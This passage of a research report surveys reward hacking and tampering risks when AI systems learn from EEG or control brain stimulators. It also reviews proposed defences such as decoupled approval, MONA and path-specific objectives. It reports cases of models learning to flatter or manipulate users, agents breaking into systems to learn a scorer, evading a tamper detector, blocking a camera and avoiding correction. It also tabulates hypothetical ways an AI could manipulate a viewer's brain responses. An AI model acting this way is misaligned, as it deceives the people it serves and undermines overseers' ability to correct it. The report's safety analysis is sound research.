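Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews to train a decoder to choose the more positive of two sentences. The decoder was right 82.9 per cent of the time with both the text and the EEG, and 79.3 per cent with the text alone. Replacing the EEG with random noise lowered the score to 75.4 per cent, so the recordings did contain useful information, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the text.

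They then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive reviews. The model did about as well as a version trained on explicit human ratings. The people in the recordings had been judging whether each sentence was positive or negative, not which of two sentences they preferred. With more training data, the model increasingly turned negative openings into positive reviews. In one example, it answered a scornful question about whether a film was needed with an enthusiastic yes. The training rewarded such reviews, but they would be a poor result for anyone who wanted honest ones.

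In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026), twenty-one people compared pairs of answers from AI models that work with both images and text. Their EEG contained some information about which answer they preferred, and real recordings were more useful than noise. But combining the EEG with an ordinary reward model, a program trained to predict people's preferences, did not yet work better than the reward model alone.

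| Study | Task | People | Decoder result | Data used to train the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2025 | Three simulated tasks | 25 | F1 of 67% (two levels), 46% (three) | No agent trained |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated robot arm | 21 | F1 of 67–72% (two levels) | Recorded |
| Kim | Simulated robot arm | 12 | Accuracy usually 70–90% | Recorded |
| Harada and Oseki | Positive film reviews | 12 | Accuracy of 82.9%, or 79.3% without EEG | Recorded |
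| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | Comparing AI answers | 21 | No gain over a reward model alone | No agent trained |

None of these systems learned from a live brain. An AI trained on recordings can't startle, bore or flatter the people who were recorded, so good behaviour in these experiments is no evidence that it would avoid manipulating a live viewer. Such an AI can still exploit errors in a reward model, because the model also scores outputs that no person has judged.

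### Music trained to raise alpha activity

Alpha activity, a brain rhythm at about 8 to 13 Hz, tends to be stronger when people are awake but relaxed, especially with their eyes closed. Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models* (2026), tried to train a music generator called MusicGen to raise it. They recorded 49 listeners, using 43 tracks in all, with a headband that had a single sensor on the forehead. Each session began in silence with the listener's eyes closed, followed by music. The score was

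(alpha with music − alpha in silence) ÷ alpha in silence

A score of 0.2 therefore means that alpha power was a fifth higher with the music.

Playing every new clip to a listener during training would have been impractical, so the team trained a reward model to predict which of two seven-second clips had the higher score. They then trained MusicGen with reinforcement learning to produce clips that the reward model rated highly. Over 7,000 training steps, the reward rose from −3 to 9.

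The team then played listeners music from the trained and untrained generators, and alpha activity fell below the silent baseline with both. In the upper alpha band, power fell by about 5,600 units with the trained generator and 7,400 with the untrained one, but the difference was not statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.381). Either the generator had exploited errors in the reward model, or the music had a real effect that the test was too small to detect.

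### When a system optimises a learned reward too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the first possibility in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels and optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

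Let d measure how far optimisation has moved the answers away from those of the original model. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) When Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated many answers and kept the one that the smaller model rated highest, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and is back to zero when d is 4. With reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), which has a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

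Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Quality could start to fall before the model had gone through its training data once. Harada and Oseki trained GPT-2 with a method of this type.

Engineers often try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that this can fail if the reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors, because the model being trained can then earn very high reward while changing little and not really improving. The reward models they tested did not seem to make such errors. Brain decoders might, because a blink or a loose sensor can produce a voltage far larger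 than the brain's own signal.

A simulated brain creates a similar risk. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) searches for images that produce a chosen EEG pattern, largely by optimising against a model that predicts EEG from images. For ordinary photographs, the best model's predictions correlated with real recordings at 0.34 on average, close to the estimated noise limit of 0.39. But an image optimised for the model may be unlike anything in its training data, so it could produce a different response in a person. The team also ran experiments with people, though the one that aimed to change their emotions used their ratings instead of their EEG.

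### Exploited reward model or a test too small

The listening test was small. The published test statistic (t = 0.32) and p-value are consistent only if at least one of the two conditions had eight recordings or fewer. If the statistic refers to the upper alpha band, the standard error was about 5,400 units and the margin of error roughly 13,000, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 11,000 units in favour of the untrained music to 15,000 in favour of the trained music. Alpha fell by 7,400 units with the untrained music, so the test can't rule out that training eliminated the fall or that it doubled it.

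There are also good reasons to distrust the reward model. Every clip from a track had the same score, so there were only 43 different scores, which allow at most 903 pairs of tracks. The model's loss, a measure of its error, fell to 0.34 on the comparisons it was trained on but only to 0.56 on comparisons held back for checking. Guessing would give a loss of about 0.69. A loss of 0.56 means the model typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 57 per cent.

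The reward model was right only somewhat more often than chance on held-back comparisons, but its scores implied far more confidence. Under the formula used to train it, a difference of x between two clips' scores means odds of eˣ to 1 that the higher-rated clip raises alpha more. Taken at face value, the rise in score from −3 to 9 means odds of about 160,000 to 1 that a clip from late in training raises alpha more than one from the start. The model's accuracy gives no basis for such odds. The training of MusicGen also had no penalty for moving away from the original model, although the team did limit how much of the model could change.

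The rising reward is therefore very weak evidence that the music raised alpha activity. But it doesn't prove exploitation as Gao, Schulman and Hilton use the term, which would require the true effect to level off or fall as the reward rose. The reward model may instead have been too inaccurate to guide the music usefully. Exploitation seems more likely than a large hidden benefit, but the test was so small that both explanations could be partly right.

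To tell them apart, the team could save the generator at several stages of training and play music from each stage to new listeners in random order. If the generator exploited the reward model, measured alpha would stop rising while the predicted reward kept rising. If the benefit was real but small, measured alpha would rise with the predicted reward, given enough listeners to detect it. Exploitation would be gaming rather than tampering, because the generator didn't alter the headband or the recordings.

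A clear rise in alpha would still not show that listeners were calmer. The baseline was recorded with eyes closed, so anyone who opened their eyes during the music would have had less alpha activity whatever they heard. Alpha is also strongest towards the back of the head, far from the headband's sensor. The team compared its scores with the headband's built-in "meditation" index, but that index comes from the same sensor. Stress ratings or heart rate would be a more independent check.

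### What an AI could do to a live viewer

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses EEG to decode whether a person is satisfied with a generated image. If the decoder indicates dissatisfaction, a language model rewrites the prompt and the system generates another image. In tests with ten people, the decoder was right 80.68 per cent of the time, after the team removed images that people rated inconsistently. The feedback doesn't change the models, so the system doesn't learn to influence the viewer.

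With one image generator, the share of images that satisfied users rose from 65 to 92 per cent. But the 65 per cent is for the first image, so some or all of the gain may have come from generating more images. Each new image also gives the decoder another chance to be wrong. If it mistakes dissatisfaction for satisfaction 20 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five unsatisfactory images is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

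A system that learned from a live brain could also learn to change the person. Stimulators and anaesthesia controllers act on the brain with electric current or drugs, and an AI that speaks, plays music or moves a robot acts through the senses. The ways of changing a person described below are hypothetical, and none of the brain-based systems in this report has used them.

| What the AI does | If the brain response is a verdict | If the aim is to relax the person |
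|---|---|---|
| Startles them | The shock hides their reaction to a later mistake | Works against the aim |
| Tires or bores them | They notice fewer mistakes | They become drowsy, which the decoder may confuse with calm |
| Soothes them | They react less to mistakes they do notice | This is the intended effect |
| Flatters them | The decoder takes a pleasant feeling for approval of the work | They may feel calmer, but only because of false praise |
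| Exploits the decoder | A joke makes them smile, and muscle activity changes the recording | A song prompts them to close their eyes, which raises alpha |

Some of these could happen without any apparent manipulation. Error responses occur when a robot does something unexpected, so viewers might react less to a robot that fumbled all the time. In Santaniello and colleagues' first study, participants called watching two of the agents "boring", and the team suspected that this had weakened the decoding.

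*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed something like the flattery route with ordinary feedback. Language models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate them. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with everyone else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had broken into a company's systems during a test, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

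Brain signals might make this kind of influence easier, because people can refuse to give a good rating to an AI that they know is flattering them, but they have much less control over their EEG. They might also make influence harder, because an involuntary response can reveal that someone is unhappy with work they would politely have praised. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the decoder detects a judgement of the work or just a pleasant feeling, and the decoders trained so far have not separated the two.

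Decoders trained on other people work poorly on a new person, so a practical system would need regular recalibration with that person's responses. If the AI had weakened the person's reactions to mistakes before a recalibration, the new decoder would treat weak reactions as normal. That would be reward-function tampering, as in the example of a stimulator whose reward function is refitted to a patient's distorted ratings.

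## Reward designs that remove the reason to tamper

A designer who expects an agent to tamper could train a detector and take away reward whenever it fires. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using REALab, the simulated environment where the agent reads its reward from the distance between two blocks. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

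Other proposals change what the agent optimises, so that tampering brings no extra reward. Each removes a path from the agent's action to its reward through the sensor, the reward function or the judge in the causal diagram.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current reward function, even if the function will have changed by the time the outcome occurs. Changing the reward function therefore can't directly raise a plan's score.

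In the earlier example of monthly refitting, stimulation dulled the patient's concern about being slow, and the refitted function raised the reward for a reading of 10 from −10 to −6. An ordinary agent that plans past the refit gains from the increase, but an agent that uses today's function does not, because the reading is still 10 and today's function still gives it −10.

Everitt and colleagues describe two versions, which differ in how the agent plans for its later actions. An agent that expects to follow the refitted function later has a reason to prevent the refit, because the actions it would take under that function would score badly by today's. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though today's function would guide all its later actions has no reason to prevent or cause a change, so it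 accepts the correction and collects diamonds. The second version suits a stimulator better, because clinicians need to be able to correct it.

In both versions, tampering with the sensor can still raise the reward. Setting the artefact E to −4 still produces a reading of 6 and a reward of −6. The function is also still refitted, so if stimulation dulls the patient's concern as a side effect, the distorted function becomes "today's function" a month later.

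### Learning the goal from evidence

In a second approach, direct learning, the agent treats the patient's ratings as evidence about a goal that it cannot change. Altering the ratings does not alter the goal, so the agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative.

This depends on the agent having a correct model of how ratings arise. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent confident that a patient doesn't mind being slow. Patients who mind give a mild rating 20 per cent of the time, and patients who don't mind give one 80 per cent of the time. After a mild rating, the agent is 80 per cent confident that the patient doesn't mind. But if stimulation makes patients who do mind give mild ratings 80 per cent of the time too, the rating is uninformative and the agent should have stayed at 50 per cent. Designers have to supply these probabilities because the agent can't learn them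 from data when nobody observes the true goal directly.

The agent may also collect evidence in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. A stimulator might briefly make a patient worse to find out how strongly they object.

A counterfactual reward function is the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For a stimulator, the safe policy could be the patient's usual continuous DBS. The agent then predicts how the patient would have rated their symptoms on continuous DBS, and its own choices can't change those ratings. In the refitting example, the patient would have reported a score of 28 instead of 16, so a reading of 10 would still earn −10.

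Engineers could estimate those ratings from periods on continuous DBS, but only if the patient's judgement returns to normal when the settings do. The method can also miss a real change of mind. A patient might discover on the new settings that steady hands matter more to them than speed, but the agent would keep using the preferences they would have had without that experience.

### Rewarding an estimate of the patient's state

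Belief-based rewards address input tampering by scoring the agent's estimate of the hidden state of the world instead of the latest reading. The agent bases this estimate on everything it has done and observed. If it has taped pictures of diamonds to its camera, it can use its own record to work out that the diamonds aren't real. Similarly, a stimulator might have recorded that one pulse shape lowers the reading by 4 and that the drop vanishes the instant the pulses stop. If its estimate of the illness-driving activity D therefore stays at 6, the stimulator gets no reward for the artefact.

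Everitt and colleagues point out that an estimate can't contain more information than the history behind it. If each step in current lowers D by 0.5 and the unrelated activity U by 1.5, the reading falls by 2, as it would if D alone had fallen by 2. With only those readings, the agent can't tell which happened. A wrist sensor might help it distinguish them, but engineers could not then use the sensor as a held-out outcome.

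*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a method that checks each new experience before the agent learns from it. The agent simulates further training with and without the experience, scores the two resulting policies by its current estimate of value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In seven simulated tasks, agents using this method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

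A stimulator could use the same check when an unfamiliar pulse pattern produces a surprisingly low reading. But the method needs starting data without tampering, and it worked no better than ordinary learning without such data. In one task, a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, and the method succeeded only when the researchers supplied a world model that the illusion did not affect. In most tasks, they also scored the simulated policies in the true environment, which nobody can do safely with a patient. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that harmful updates can pass the check if the agent has already learned to value the wrong thing. For example, a stimulator whose early recordings showed D and U falling together could learn to value both.

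### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval, a method proposed by Uesato and colleagues, separates the action an agent takes from the action a supervisor judges. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose a clinician scores treatment at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score the system records. If the clinician judges the action just taken, treatment earns 1 and tampering earns 5. With decoupled approval, let p be the fraction of the time that the agent tampers. The average recorded scores are then

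treatment: 1 + 5p

tampering: 0 + 5p

Treatment stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers. In REALab, a standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes, while two decoupled agents tampered in 6 and 12 per cent. An agent with a secure reward also disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, so some of the tampering was probably accidental. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered in 18 and 26 per cent. The approval came from a program that knew the task well, so these figures don't reflect the mistakes a human supervisor would make.

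The guarantee assumes that tampering raises every answer equally. Uesato and colleagues note that it fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score only when the question is about that same action. In the example, treatment would then score 1 and tampering 5p, so tampering would score higher once the agent tampered more than 20 per cent of the time. If the patient is the supervisor, pleasant stimulation could have this effect by raising their approval of more such stimulation but of nothing else. A clinician would be a safer supervisor because the current doesn't reach the clinician's brain.

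A supervisor cannot approve a change in current every two seconds, so they would have to judge larger plans, such as a day's programme. Uesato and colleagues also expect approval to work best for larger actions, but warn that a single large action could contain a whole sequence of tampering.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the agent's reason to prepare for tampering later. It trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful that action will be. In one test, an agent earned reward for pushing blocks into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one of the two blocks and then collect the reward for both, but the one-step agent did not.

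A stimulator trained this way would gain nothing from making a patient easier to please next month, but it would still gain from causing an artefact that lowered the next reading. The overseer's forecast also must not depend on the results of the agent's actions. In another test, the agent summarised loan applications and was supposed to omit the applicant's nationality. When the approval it received depended on the decision a fixed model made from the summary, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. This restriction is awkward in medicine because clinicians normally judge settings by how the patient responds, though they could still use results from earlier patients.

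### Counting only the path through the illness

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general method that includes several of these designs as special cases. The designer chooses which paths from action to reward should count. The agent's score includes the effect of its action along those paths, while everything else takes the value it would have had under a default action.

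In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream, but a person stands on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, earning a reward of 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores each plan as though the person were still in the way. The short path then looks worthless, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1.

For the invented stimulator, the path through D should count, and the agent's effects on U and on the artefact E should not. The effect of D still has to pass through the sensor to reach the reading, so the designer removes only the agent's influence on the sensor. If the default action is to leave the current alone, U stays at 4 and E at 0, and the score is

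−(D after the chosen action + 4 + 0)

| What the agent does | Reading | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score | Symptom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −10 | −10 | 28 |
| Lowers D by 4 | 6 | −6 | −6 | 16 |
| Lowers U by 4 | 6 | −6 | −10 | 28 |
| Sets E to −4 | 6 | −6 | −10 | 28 |
| Lowers D by 1 and U by 3 | 6 | −6 | −9 | 25 |

The path-specific score rises only when the patient improves. But to compute it, the designers must know how much each action changes D, and the electrode records only the sum of D, U and E. They also need to know what U and E would have been under the default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how U and E normally change, or holding them at their present values. In a patient taking levodopa, present values could be out of date within hours.

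Suppose the designers have the right diagram but the wrong numbers. They believe each step in current lowers D by 1.5 and U by 0.5, when it actually lowers D by 0.5 and U by 1.5. Two steps should score −9, but their formula gives −(3 + 4), or −7, so the agent receives credit for lowering D by 3 when it lowered D by 1.

The original problem can return if the designers leave an arrow out of the diagram. If they overlook the effect of stimulation on E and estimate D by subtracting U from the reading, an artefact again earns as much reward as real treatment. They could also cut a path that does some good. If suppressing U relieved tremor, for example, the agent would have no reason to suppress it.

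Experiments can't provide all the missing numbers. Suppose stimulation helps a patient to move, and moving then changes both D and the artefact in the next recording. To count the change in D but not the artefact, the designers need the D that would follow if the patient moved, together with the artefact that would follow if the patient kept still, and no patient can do both at once. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that multi-step effects like this can be calculated in a simulator but not identified from experiments without further assumptions. If the designers use a simulator, the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

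Even a correct score doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulation of content recommendation, the same researchers removed the system's incentive to change its users' preferences. The preferences still drifted, though more slowly, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Likewise, a stimulator with no incentive to alter mood could still alter it if the current that best lowered D also affected mood.

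*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a related idea to reward models for language models. It separates features that should determine the reward from those that shouldn't, such as an answer's length, and aims to keep the second group from affecting the reward. Engineers could try treating muscle activity in a brain decoder the same way, but they would again have to know which features were irrelevant.

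### When the patient is also the judge

Everitt and colleagues' guarantees for current, counterfactual and directly learned reward functions assume that the reward function, or the data that trains it, is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Numbers stored in a computer can meet this condition fairly well, but a patient's judgement can't, because it influences whether they go for a walk, take a tablet or call the clinic, as well as how they rate their treatment.

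Suppose stimulation makes a patient restless, so that they walk about for most of the day. Beta activity drops before each movement, and the average reading falls from 10 to 8. Today's reward function gives −8 instead of −10, so the agent gains 2 by changing what the patient wants to do. Keeping the reward function fixed doesn't help, because the path runs

action → patient's wishes → movement → reading → reward

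The reward is the same whether the extra activity is good for the patient or an early sign of mania.

A path-specific objective doesn't need the privacy assumption. Its designers could compute the score with the patient's wishes held at their default values. But they would need to predict how the patient would behave if stimulation changed the rest of the brain without changing those wishes, even though the same current may act on both. In depression, excluding every effect that passes through the patient's wishes would also remove the reward for part of the recovery.

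*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this kind of problem with a reward function that depends on a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, all of which an AI can change. It shows that existing alignment methods may then reward questionable influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting which policies a system may use, including by limiting how far they shift a person's preferences or beliefs. That limit wouldn't be enough for a stimulator, because recovery from depression might change a person as much as the onset of mania.

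### Simpler safeguards

Designers can also restrict the agent or its equipment. They can forbid actions known to corrupt the reading, such as fast ramps in current, or give an anaesthesia system no control over muscle relaxants. This requires no estimate of D, but it protects only against forms of tampering that someone has identified. A cap on the current also limits the size of unforeseen effects, though a small current may still produce an artefact.

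With a sensor at a second site, the reward could use the worse of the two readings. If an artefact lowers the first reading from 10 to 6 but leaves the second at 10, the agent gains nothing. If the agent lowers U at both sites, both readings fall to 6 and it gains the full 4.

Keeping a fixed reward function on a separate computer prevents the agent from rewriting it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this isolation would hold against a sufficiently capable agent, but a stimulator that can only choose a current within narrow limits is unlikely to break into that computer. It is more likely to tamper with its reward through the sensor or the patient, which isolation does not prevent.

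| Safeguard | Artefact | Unrelated brain activity | Change in patient's judgement | Wrong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid certain actions | Prevents known causes | Prevents known causes | Prevents known causes | Remains wrong |
| Cap the current | May reduce it | May reduce it | May reduce it | Limits the harm |
| Sense at a second site | Helps if only one site is affected | Fails if both sites record it | No protection | Remains wrong |
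| Fix the reward function outside the device | No protection | No protection | Stops distorted ratings from changing the function | Remains wrong |

For a stimulator with few actions, limits and a second sensor are probably the better place to start, because designers can test them without a full causal model of the patient. The more elaborate designs become more useful when the stimulator can take so many actions that nobody can list all the dangerous ones.

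None of the designs corrects a badly chosen signal, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave that problem open. In the earlier example where the current itself did harm, an agent with a perfect path-specific objective for lowering D would still set the current to 6 and leave the patient worse off than with no treatment. A cap on the current would prevent this, but designers could find the right cap only by measuring symptoms.
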